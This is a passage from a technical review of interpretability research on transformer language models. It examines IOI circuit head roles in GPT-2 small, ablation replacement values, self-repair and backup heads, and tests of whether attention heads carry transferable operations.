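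- **Minimality:** every head v should matter in some setting. There should be a subset K such that removing v as well as K changes F noticeably. Every head passed, with changes of at least 1% of F(M).

Faithfulness is fairly easy to achieve. A smaller circuit had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, even though it left out the two heads that lower the right answer's score and the backup heads that copy the name once the name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues preferred the larger circuit because the smaller one did worse on completeness.

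None of these formulas includes a head's role, so swapping the labels "duplicate-token head" and "S-inhibition head" without changing the set of heads would leave the scores the same. Even minimality, which considers heads one by one, tests only whether each head belongs in the circuit. For name mover 9.6, Wang and colleagues first removed the other two name movers, which left a logit difference of 1.91. Removing 9.6 as well *raised* it to 2.11, and the head passed because the criterion counts a change in either direction. The failures on completeness don't show which role is wrong either, since the subsets with large gaps mix heads from several classes.

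A different experiment comes closer to testing the proposed procedure. If the model finds the answer by dropping repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences like "Mary had a good day", and the model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting another "John" instead lowered the rate to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors. This supports step 2 of the procedure but is weaker evidence about which head performs it. Wang and colleagues note that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their account doesn't cover.

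### From a negative effect to a general operation

Wang and colleagues called heads 10.7 and 11.10 "negative name movers" and guessed that they help the model hedge its predictions. The label describes the heads' effect on the correct answer in one task, but there seems to be little reason for a model to learn a head that works against correct answers.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and proposed that it performs a more general operation, which they call *copy suppression*. When the text so far is "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". On the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so the head lowers the logit for "Mary". The harm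 to the task is a side effect of an operation that lowers the model's prediction error overall.

Most of the evidence for this role comes from the head's weights. To test the head's output, McDougall and colleagues simulated the head attending to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell the most. In real text, this also held in 78% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token.

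To test the head's attention, they gave it a query representing a predicted token and compared the resulting scores for every token it might attend to. The predicted token itself scored highest in 95.7% of cases. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score possible output tokens, so the head might only have been matching similar vectors. As a control, they replaced the query with the vector for a token present in the text, and the match became much less reliable. The head therefore responds to the model's predictions, and not just to repetition.

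They then measured how much of the head's behaviour this account covers. They removed everything from the head's output except what copy suppression requires. Each attended token could only lower its own logit, and only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly could contribute. They compared the result with a mean ablation of the head's whole direct effect on the logits:

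share explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head ablated)

D is the average KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) from the model's normal predictions. The explained share was 76.9% with both the head's output and its attention restricted. Restricting only the output gave 81.1% and restricting only the attention gave 95.2%, so most of the unexplained part lies in the head's output.

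This experiment is also an ablation, but it tests a role description in a way that Wang and colleagues' three criteria don't. It deletes whatever the description leaves out, so a wrong description would have scored badly. The remaining 23% is real behaviour that the description misses. McDougall and colleagues also say that they can't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will suppress a token, and that the idealised queries don't fully match those the head actually receives.

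### What later work has confirmed and revised

Much of the later research assumes these labels are correct. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats the S-inhibition heads' position and token signals as variables to locate in the model, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* uses the published roles to choose which heads to ablate. Such uses don't add evidence for the labels, but a few recent studies do.

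*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured how each head's effect depends on the rest of the model, and found different patterns for the main classes of head. Restoring name mover 9.9 alone, in a run on a sentence with three unrelated names, raised the logit difference by about 2.6. Restoring a duplicate-token or induction head alone did almost nothing, as expected if these heads only supply information for others to use. The heads also depend on one another in the expected order. In all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that supposedly feeds it, ablating either one reduced the other's effect. Head 10.7 was no longer harmful once the name movers were removed, which fits copy suppression, since there was less copying to suppress. The label "backup name mover" had the least support. Of the four backups that most resemble name movers, three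 had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present.

Ordinary text also provides some support. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks heads by how much their attention depends on context, after accounting for which tokens are present and how often they occur together. Name movers rank high. Duplicate-token heads rank near the bottom, as expected if they only look for an earlier copy of the same token.

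Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, supplied part of the missing check on the duplicate-token heads. They split GPT-2 small's weight matrices into thousands of simple pieces, each reading one direction and writing another. In head 3.0, a piece that responds mainly to "John" accounts for most of the attention from the second "John" to the first, and removing it largely suppressed that attention. They also traced the output of heads 3.0 and 5.5 into S-inhibition head 8.6. But they describe what head 3.0 writes as a sign that a name has been repeated, whereas Wang and colleagues' patching results suggest that the S-inhibition heads need the repeated name's position. No one has yet shown directly in the weights that the duplicate-token heads copy position information.

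Cao and colleagues' findings on name mover 9.6 are harder to reconcile with its label. The most important piece they found responds to women in general, promoting women's names and suppressing men's, and they found no piece specific to "Mary". That would be enough to choose between "Mary" and "John" on this prompt, but the head must do more. A head that used only gender would favour the same few names whichever woman it attended to, and could not have scored above 95% on a copying test that drew on a list of 100 names. It is more likely that they found no piece for "Mary" because their pieces were too coarse, a limitation they acknowledge. They also worked mainly with one prompt, so an obvious next step would be to test pairs of names of the same gender.

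In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) also found directions inside head 9.6 that seem to have different functions. One separates names from actions, one picks out people and is often stronger at their first mention, and one responds to the first token of any text. They say they haven't established what each direction causes. Still, if the head has several functions, "name mover" describes either the role of one part of it or the role of the whole head on this task, and the specification should make clear which.

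The procedure doesn't determine these roles. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a one-layer, two-head model that solves a symbolic version of the task perfectly. One head attends to both names in the opening clause, and the other attends to the subject of the main clause and the name that isn't repeated. Neither head matches any of the three main classes in GPT-2 small, so a model's ability to do the task isn't a reason to expect it to have a name mover.

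### Input condition, operation, output, reader

The arguments for the name movers and for head 10.7 are the most convincing of the set. Each identifies what sets the head off, what it does with what it reads, what it writes and what uses the result, and has separate evidence for most of these. Applying the same four headings to the other heads makes the gaps easier to see:

| | Duplicate-token heads | S-inhibition heads | Name movers | Head 10.7 |
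|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input condition | The current token has occurred before | A repeated name; what directs attention to it is only partly known | A query that steers attention away from "John" | The model is predicting a token that has already appeared |
| Operation | Copy the earlier token's position (inferred from patching) | Pass on the position and name | Copy the attended name | Copy the attended token with the sign reversed |
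| Output | A position signal | A position signal and a weaker name signal | A higher logit for the name | A lower logit for the token |
| Reader | Values of the S-inhibition heads | Queries of the name movers | The logits | Mainly the logits |

Different experiments provide the evidence for each row. Path patching identifies the reader, tests on the weights or on new inputs establish the operation, and altered signals like those in the S-inhibition experiment show what the output contains. The rows also constrain one another, because each head must write something that the next can read.

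Heads with different roles can look the same when judged only by attention and ablation. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, and uses mean ablation to find the head in each that does most to favour the correct name over the repeated one. In all three models, this head attends from the end of the prompt to the second occurrence of the repeated name, as the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small do. But its output lowers that name's logit directly, whereas the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend.

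## What does ablating a component show?

An ablation compares a model's normal run with one in which a component's output is replaced. The runs can differ for several reasons. The model loses what the component normally contributed, and later parts process the replacement value like any other input. Those later parts may then contribute more or less than usual. A drop in the logit difference combines these effects into one number.

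### The replacement value

Suppose a component has the value 5 on the prompt under study (the clean run) and 3 on a contrasting prompt with a different right answer. Ahmad and colleagues, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, use two such values to place any replacement v on a scale:

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint of the two values and Δ is the contrasting value minus the clean one, so m = 4 and Δ = −2. λ is called the *dose*. Its size is v's distance from the midpoint divided by the clean value's distance from the midpoint, and it is negative if v and the clean value are on opposite sides of the midpoint.

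| Replacement | v | λ |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean run) | 5 | +1 |
| Mean of the two prompts | 4 | 0 |
| Value from the contrasting prompt | 3 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |

At a dose of 0, the component favours neither prompt. The swap gives it exactly the value it has on the contrasting prompt. Zero ablation goes four times as far in the same direction, so it is not a neutral choice.

If the researcher zero-ablates the component on the contrasting prompt, the clean value becomes 3, Δ becomes +2 and the dose is +4, so the ablation exaggerates the signal it was supposed to remove. It does remove the component's information about which prompt the model was given, because the component's value is now 0 on both. But later parts of the model also receive a value well outside the range from 3 to 5, and the output may change for that reason alone.

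Mean ablation avoids this on average, but not for every pair of prompts. If the two values are 4.1 and 3.9 and the average over the reference inputs is 4.5, the dose is +5, because the formula divides by a small contrast. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in their data. For name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small, the median dose under mean ablation was almost exactly 0. However, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of the pairs at head 9.6 and 8% at head 9.9, so mean ablation was more often an extreme intervention on head 9.6.

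The effect of resample ablation depends on which prompts supply the replacement. If half of them resemble the clean prompt and half resemble the contrasting one, each draw is about equally likely to change nothing (a dose of +1) or make a full swap (a dose of −1). The average dose is 0, but hardly any individual run gets that dose.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, proposed replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least damage to the model's average performance. They reason that an ordinary ablation removes information and may also insert a value that distorts later computation, and that only the effect of removing information measures how much the model needed the component. On the IOI task, the optimal constant usually gave much smaller effects than the standard methods did, which suggests that much of the damage in a standard ablation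 comes from the replacement value.

The choice of ablation also matters for whole circuits. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that a circuit's faithfulness score can change considerably with details such as the type of ablation, or whether researchers ablate whole components or only the connections between them. They argue that the ablation partly defines the task. If the replacement values still carry some of the information the task requires, the circuit doesn't have to supply it. Wang and colleagues' 87% faithfulness score for the IOI circuit therefore applies to that circuit under mean ablation with their particular reference sentences.

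### Generic importance

Even with a better replacement value, ablating a component that much of the network relies on will lower the logit difference on IOI sentences, and it would lower performance on most other text as well. An experimenter who tests only IOI sentences can't tell from the drop whether the component is specialised for that task or used much more widely.

The usual remedy is to compare the chosen components with others that resemble them. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used this control to study whether a model that explains its answer reuses the computation that produced the answer. In early tests on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, he inserted a cue into the prompt to influence the answer and ranked 476 components by how much of the cue's effect each accounted for. The top 24 recovered 91% of the effect, 2.85 times as much as random sets of 24 components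 matched for layer and type.

Without that third, "5% of the components recover 91% of the effect" would sound as though the other 95% hardly matter. The ratio also depended on what he measured. It was 2.85 when he scored the model's predictions at a single position, but 1.28 when he added up the changes over the whole sequence. With the whole-sequence measure, one randomly chosen component reproduced 104% of the full effect by itself.

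Eftekharizadeh thinks a sum over the sequence is a poor way to find the pathway from cue to answer, since almost any disturbance changes some predictions somewhere. He therefore does not conclude from the lower ratio that the pathway is unreal. His reasoning seems plausible, but it means the evidence for a specialised set of components depends on choosing the right measurement. The test also used only 35 items. For the computation that produces the explanation, the ratio was 2.42 at first but only 1.85 on a separate set of items, below the threshold of 2 he had set in advance.

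His baseline also leaves something out. Matching for layer and type doesn't match for how much the rest of the model uses a component, so the top 24 could still include some that are important for everything. A more direct check is to measure the damage to unrelated text. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, did this for the IOI circuit. They removed the three name movers together with eight more heads, choosing the eight in different ways:

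| Eight further heads | Accuracy on IOI | Change on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| The documented backup heads | 71% | 0.09 |
| The top heads by a gradient-based importance score | 18% | 0.47 |

The last column is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. Removing the second set damages IOI far more, but the set contains none of the documented backups, and removing it also disturbs predictions on unrelated text five times as much. Greater damage to IOI doesn't show that a set is more central to the task, so Gong and colleagues judged a set by how closely removing it reproduced the effects of removing the documented heads, and did not count extra damage in its favour.

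A component that passes all these controls matters more for this behaviour than similar components do, and matters less for other behaviours. But it may not perform the operation it is labelled with. For example, if a computer's adding circuit had its own power supply, removing that supply would stop the additions and leave everything else running.

### When other parts make up the difference

A component can also matter a great deal even when ablating it has little effect. On Gong and colleagues' IOI prompts, the intact model's logit for the right name was 2.57 higher than for the wrong one. Removing all three name movers, the heads that contribute most to producing the right name, lowered this difference by only 0.28, to 2.29.

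Other combinations show why. Gong and colleagues also removed eight heads that Wang and colleagues had called "backup name movers":

| Heads removed | Sum of the individual effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven does 1.9 times the damage expected from their individual effects. This resembles the max(a, b) example, where the output survives losing either input but not both. Even a complete list of single ablations would not have predicted the 1.30.

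Researchers noticed the same thing in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual sentences, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first was the layer's *direct effect*, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer without passing through any later layer. The second was how much that logit dropped when they ablated the layer.

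For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the effect of ablating the layer. One would expect the ablation effect to be at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its direct effect and may also damage later layers that depend on its output. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 began to contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off, though they note that the model only partly replaces the lost effect.

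Some late MLP layers also responded to the ablation, but in a different way. These layers normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer. After the ablation that score was already lower, and they reduced it by less. This also limits the damage, but these layers have not taken over the ablated layer's work.

The result is more surprising because McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random units during training and so encourages the network to develop redundant components. Without dropout, nothing in the model's training resembled an ablation.

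Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single heads on ordinary text, using several families of models. They defined it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the right token's logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Self-repair occurred when many of the heads in the later layers were ablated, but it was usually incomplete and varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens the logit even rose after the ablation. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit, so ranking heads by ablation could give a very different order from ranking them by direct effect.

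Part of the self-repair, possibly 30%, came from a step that most analyses ignore. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a head often shortens the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′, and everything that remains counts for more. If the ablation changes the head's direct effect by ΔDE,

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

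Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 · 10 − 1.02 · 0.5 = −0.31. This drop is about two-fifths smaller than the head's direct effect, although no other component changed its output. If the ratio were 1.06, the logit would rise by 0.07, and the head would look harmful.

The ablation method also affects this. Rushing and Nanda tested one head of a small model, Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 for 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that model sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head's direct effect was positive. No attention or MLP layer came after that head, so only rescaling could have caused the increase.

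Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the self-repair to small groups of MLP neurons. These neurons normally erase what earlier components write, and they erase less of it after the ablation. The groups differed between prompts, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

### Looking for backups

If the backups do little while the name movers are working, ablating heads one by one in the intact model is a poor way to find them. Gong and colleagues prove this for an extreme case. Suppose the output is

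output = q + (1 − q) · b

where q is 1 if the primary components are present and 0 if they are not, and b is the backup's activation, normally 1. In the intact model, q = 1 and the output is 1. Ablating the backup gives 1 + 0 · 0 = 1, so nothing changes, and a small change to b has no effect either. Now imagine another component whose activation is also 1 but which has no connection to the output. It has the same activation as the backup, the same lack of effect when ablated, and the same lack of effect when nudged. Any score that uses only these three facts must rate the two components equally.

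Removing the primary components distinguishes the backup from the unconnected component. With q = 0, the output equals b, so it is 1 with the backup in place and 0 without it. Removing the unconnected component still does not change the output.

*Conditional co-ablation* applies this idea to every head. A researcher first names a primary set P, such as the three name movers. The score for another head u is

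score(u) = E(effect of ablating u once P is gone) − E(effect of ablating u alone)

E measures how much an ablation changes the model's predictions. If v_i is the change in the logit of token i, and p_i is the probability that the intact model gives that token, then

E = Σ p_i · (v_i − v̄)², averaged over prompts

where v̄ is the average change, weighted by the same probabilities. Raising every logit equally therefore counts as no change, as it should. The subtraction matters because a head that is always important would otherwise rank high. Using only the first term found the documented backups much less well.

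To test their method, Gong and colleagues used it to rank 141 heads of GPT-2 small and checked where the eight documented backups placed. The method's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, was 0.941. The best attribution score based on the intact model reached 0.665, and guessing gives 0.5. However, only four of the method's top eight heads were documented backups.

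They then checked whether any disturbance of similar size would give the same ranking. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and effect on the predictions. Removing these sets gave an AUC of about 0.40. Rescaling doesn't explain the result either, because holding the scaling factors at their normal values raised the AUC to 0.983.

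Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backups' response protects the behaviour. After removing the name movers, they held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, which kept them from responding. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This is good evidence that the change in the backups' outputs offsets some of the effect of removing the name movers.

The high AUC is less informative about the heads' role because the labels used to compute it came from a similar experiment. Wang and colleagues originally identified the backup heads by removing the name movers and seeing which heads then wrote more of the right name. Ranking heads by that increase gives an AUC of 0.971. So the test mainly shows that two ways of measuring a response to ablation agree.

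Gong and colleagues anticipated this and made a second list without removing anything. They found five heads that attend to the right name and have weights that copy it, but contribute little in the intact model. Three of the five are documented backups. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list.

The proof rules out finding a perfectly dormant backup from its activation and the effects of changing it, but doesn't rule out finding one by examining what it reads and writes. In the intact model, the documented backups gave the right name about six times as much attention as other heads did. Ranking heads by this attention alone gave an AUC of 0.96, slightly better than conditional co-ablation. However, the attention ranking requires knowing in advance what a name mover attends to, whereas conditional co-ablation requires only the primary set.

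The evidence from other tasks is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with a separate measure of how much each head repairs, across twelve combinations of prompts and removed heads. The correlation was positive in eleven of them, but the average was only 0.12.

### Counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues explain the same kind of result differently. They propose that later parts of the model respond to the upstream signal all the time, at a fixed rate, rather than starting to compensate when something upstream fails. On this account, an ablation merely reveals the response by changing the signal.

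They tested the idea on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the *core*, that accounted for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then set the core to various doses and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict. To a good approximation,

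contribution = own + γ · λ

where "own" is what the direction contributes when the core's dose is 0, and γ is its fixed rate of response. If γ is negative, the direction contributes less the stronger the core's signal is, and they call it a *counterweight*. If γ is positive, it passes the signal on, and they call it a *relay*.

For example, the line fitted to one neuron in Gemma 2 9B for true statements is −0.33 − 0.73λ. In the intact model (λ = 1), the neuron contributes −1.06, which works against the right verdict. When the core's signal is removed (λ = 0), it contributes −0.33. A researcher who knew only these two results might say that the neuron "compensated" by 0.73 after the ablation. On Ahmad and colleagues' account, the neuron followed the same rule in both runs, and its contribution changed because the core's signal it opposes was gone.

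Of the 81 directions, 68 had a rate that differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, so opposition was common but not universal. The proportions also depend on how the directions were chosen, since Ahmad and colleagues looked for ones that promote or suppress words like "true" and "false".

They checked the straight line by fitting it at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and then measuring the contributions at +½ and −½. Its predictions were typically off by 9% of the range over which each direction varied. A slightly curved line predicted the new points better, and none of the lines fit beyond −1, where the responses levelled off. The experiment therefore supports a smooth, graded response but doesn't establish that it is exactly linear.

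Later directions tended to have larger rates when their input weights more closely matched what the core writes. This correlation came from the weights alone and ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across models. It is evidence that the rate reflects how the model is wired, although the weights didn't predict whether a direction would be a counterweight or a relay.

For the IOI circuit, Ahmad and colleagues then used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and examined ten heads in the two layers after them. Seven followed the line, all with negative rates. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had by far the largest rate, −0.89, and the next largest was −0.13. Ahmad and colleagues list five of the seven as backups.

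### What the dispute means for the word "backup"

Both groups agree that some later heads contribute more after the name movers are removed, but they disagree about the rule that produces the increase. If "backup" describes a role, it seems to mean that the head does the name movers' job only when they fail. Alternatively, the head may always do the same thing, but do more or less of it depending on what the name movers have written.

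An ordinary ablation can't distinguish these rules. Here are two invented heads whose contributions depend on the dose given to the name movers:

| Dose | +1 | +½ | 0 | −½ | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head with a fixed rate (0.3 − 0.2λ) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Head that switches on below +¼ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both heads' outputs rise from 0.1 to 0.3 when an ablation takes the dose from +1 to 0. Preventing the rise would do the same damage in both cases, so holding the backups' outputs fixed, as Gong and colleagues did, doesn't distinguish the heads either. Only intermediate and reversed doses distinguish them.

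The fixed-rate head also shows that a counterweight need not oppose the right answer overall. Its rate is negative, but its contribution is small and positive at every dose in the table, and it grows as the others contribute less. Someone could reasonably call the head a backup, though not a dormant one.

Gong and colleagues have already measured some intermediate cases. They reduced the name movers' output in steps and recorded how much ablating a backup then lowered the logit difference, averaged over the eight backups:

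| Share of the name movers' output removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from ablating one backup | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

The steps are almost equal, and the backups already have nearly half their final effect before anything has happened to the name movers. Gong and colleagues present this as evidence that the backups are recruited gradually, but Ahmad and colleagues' account would predict it too. It also fits Vaidyanathan and colleagues' finding that three of the four backups most like name movers had about the same effect with or without the name movers.

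A head could still act as a switch, because these numbers are averages. If each prompt had its own threshold, the head could switch on abruptly on each prompt while the average rose smoothly. The same objection applies to Ahmad and colleagues' lines, which average over hundreds of pairs. Plotting the response to finely spaced doses on single prompts would show whether the head switches on abruptly.

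Head 10.6 would be a good component to examine first. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution to the right name rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. But in Ahmad and colleagues' main analysis, its rate was −0.012, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a component that barely responds in the normal range but becomes active after an ablation would count against their explanation.

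Head 10.6 isn't yet such a case, because the two experiments differ. Gong and colleagues set three name movers to zero and measured what the head wrote directly. Ahmad and colleagues changed only two name movers, stayed mostly within the natural range, and measured the head's total effect. When they used a different reference for the same data, all ten heads, including 10.6, followed the line. To find out whether 10.6 is such a case, someone would have to run both measurements on it with the same name movers and doses.

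Even if the fixed-rate account is right for all these heads, they wouldn't all have the same role. Head 10.7 suppresses copying, so when the name movers write less, it suppresses less, which favors the correct name. A backup name mover is thought to copy the name. Both produce a negative rate, so we can't tell from the rate which operation a head performs.

The difference matters for the figures from the start of this dispute. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, the circuit lost their direct contribution of 2.52 logits. The contribution of the eight backups rose by 1.11, and that of the other 133 heads, which include head 10.7, rose by 1.17, from −0.77 to +0.39. So the documented backups account for slightly less than half of the attention heads' compensation, and some of the rest probably comes from heads that stopped suppressing the name.

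To find out what a particular backup does, a researcher would have to look at how the name movers influence it. Ahmad and colleagues found that, across the ten IOI heads, the size of the rate correlated at 0.82 with how well the name movers' output matched each head's query weights, but did not correlate with the match to its key or value weights. This suggests that the name movers mainly affect where the later heads attend, rather than what those heads do with the tokens they attend to, though ten heads is a small sample.

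We can test that hypothesis on head 10.6 by removing the name movers while keeping the head's queries as they were in the intact model. If the head's contribution no longer rises, the head was copying names all along, and the name movers' output was keeping its attention elsewhere. If the contribution still rises, the increase must come from the keys or values the head reads, or from the rescaling.

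Another useful question is whether heads such as 10.6 also compensate for the name movers when nothing has been ablated. The model's training never included an ablation, but it may have included sentences on which the name movers produce little output. If heads such as 10.6 reliably supply the name on those sentences, compensating for the name movers is part of how the model normally completes text, and "backup" would be a fair description of their role. If no such sentences are found, "backup" describes only what these heads do after the name movers are ablated.

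## Does an attention head carry the operation attributed to it?

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests whether heads that seem to control an operation, such as a head whose removal ruins a model's arithmetic, actually signal the rest of the model to perform it. The study used three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Quirke looked for heads that pass the usual tests for a role, then copied their activations from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for another, to see whether the model would perform the first operation instead.

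His prompts covered five families of simple computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers (such as odd or even), dates, and clock times. Each family included opposing operations, such as adding and subtracting hours, so a successful transfer should change the answer.

### Four tests

Quirke first zero-ablates a head at every token and measures how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. A head is selective if this drop is larger for one family than for any other. He keeps the five most selective heads for each model and family. If a head is selective, the model depends on it more for that family's computation than for the others he tried.

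A simple classifier given the activations of all five heads identified the family correctly 76% to 93% of the time. It did at least as well with random heads from the same layers, so this is little evidence about these heads in particular. Identifying the family also isn't the same as identifying the operation. For the Mistral comparison heads, the classifier identified the family 91% of the time, but from the leading head it identified the particular comparison (largest, smallest and so on) only 4% of the time.

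In the third test, repair, Quirke ablates a head and then restores the head's own activations from the same prompt, at either the prompt's tokens or the answer's tokens. Restoring them everywhere would undo the ablation by definition, so this test can only show where the head's output matters. In Qwen, the leading arithmetic head matters at the answer's tokens, where restoring its activations repairs all the damage. Restoring them at the prompt's tokens repairs 2%.

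The last test is to move a head's activation from one prompt to another. If the activation specifies the operation, the model should then perform the source prompt's operation. Quirke required the model's preferred answer to change, not just its score.

A head could pass the first three tests and fail the fourth. Suppose it writes the same vector on every date question, and later layers need that vector to handle dates at all. Zeroing the vector impairs the model's answers to date questions, a classifier can identify date questions from it, and restoring it repairs the answers. But the vector is the same for "before" and "after", so moving it between those prompts changes nothing.

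### Moving addition into a subtraction prompt

Clock-time arithmetic in Qwen looked like a good candidate for transfer. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats (natural-log units), which cut its probability to about 15% of what it was. The largest drop on any other family was 0.486 nats. The leading head was L0H0 (layer 0, head 0). Restoring its activations in the prompt repaired 0.82 of the damage, while restoring them at the answer repaired only 0.06. "Damage" here apparently means the damage from removing L0H0 alone.

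Quirke then moved L0H0's activations from prompts that add hours into matched prompts that subtract them. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which more than triples its probability. Without controls, this result would suggest that the head carries addition.

He used three main controls:

- **Same computation:** the source and target ask for the same operation but differ in wording or other context.
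- **Same answer:** the source and target have the same answer but require different operations.
- **Matched random:** the researcher makes a random change of the same size.

If a control moves the scores as much as the real transfer does, the transfer's effect may come from the context, the answer or the size of the disturbance. The same-computation control, which had no operation to switch, raised the score of the source's answer by 1.338, so a switch of operation isn't needed to explain the real transfer's 1.209. Quirke gives no confidence intervals for these figures, so I draw no conclusion from the control being slightly larger.

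Suppose, for example, that the source problem is to find the time 2 hours after 3:00, and the target problem is to find the time 1 hour before 9:00. If the head carries addition, the model should add the target's numbers and answer 10:00. If the head carries the source's context, the model should lean towards 5:00, the source's answer. When Quirke scored different kinds of answer separately, the scores for the source's answers, other answers that fitted the source's operation, and impossible or wrongly formatted answers all moved together.

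The head's position helps explain this. A head in layer 0 reads the token vectors before any other component has modified them, so it can only write a weighted mixture of information about single tokens. It could pass along the word "after", but would probably also pass along some of the numbers and the wording.

### How far the failure extends

The other heads that mattered at the prompt did no better:

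| Head | Family | Share of damage repaired in the prompt | Change in the source's answer after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen L0H0 | Times | 0.82 | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama L0H5 | Digits | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama L8H11 | Comparison | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama L6H4 | Comparison | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral L25H12 | Dates | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral L8H1 | Comparison | 0.95 | +0.126 (a control moved about as much) |

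L25H12 behaves much like the hypothetical head with a fixed vector. L8H1 was a poor candidate from the start because the classifier could barely decode the particular comparison from it.

A test that always fails may be insensitive, so Quirke looked for cases where transfer should work. When he gave Qwen a prompt that didn't specify which comparison to make, adding a vector known to represent one raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. But the vector never overrode a prompt that explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. He also trained three copies of a tiny model to add and subtract, each from a different random starting point. In one, he found a compact state that could override the prompt's operation. Moving it raised the override rate from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the best random control. The other two formed no such state, so they couldn't be used to test the method.

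These controls show that the method can work, but not that it would detect an operation carried by attention heads in a real model when the prompt asks for something else. Only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family received the full set of transfer tests. Quirke therefore claims that some of the four kinds of evidence can be present without the others, not that portable states are absent.

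### Function vectors

The vector that worked in Qwen was a *function vector*, a kind of vector that Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, had introduced. They studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt, such as "hot: cold, big: small, clean:". Their method has three steps:

1. Average each head's output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate the task.
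2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer show a task, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the right answer's probability rises.
3. Keep the heads with the largest average rise across tasks, and add up their average outputs for the task of interest.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the vector came from 10 of the 448 heads. Adding it to the residual stream raised accuracy on prompts with no examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks. It also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing an *antonym* from 2.4% to 52.7%.

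Todd and colleagues succeeded where Quirke failed because they averaged over many prompts, which removes most of what is specific to any one of them, and moved ten heads together. Their selection method also matters. Step 2 is already a transfer test, so it picks out heads whose outputs work in another prompt. Quirke chose heads by the damage their removal caused, which might not select the same heads.

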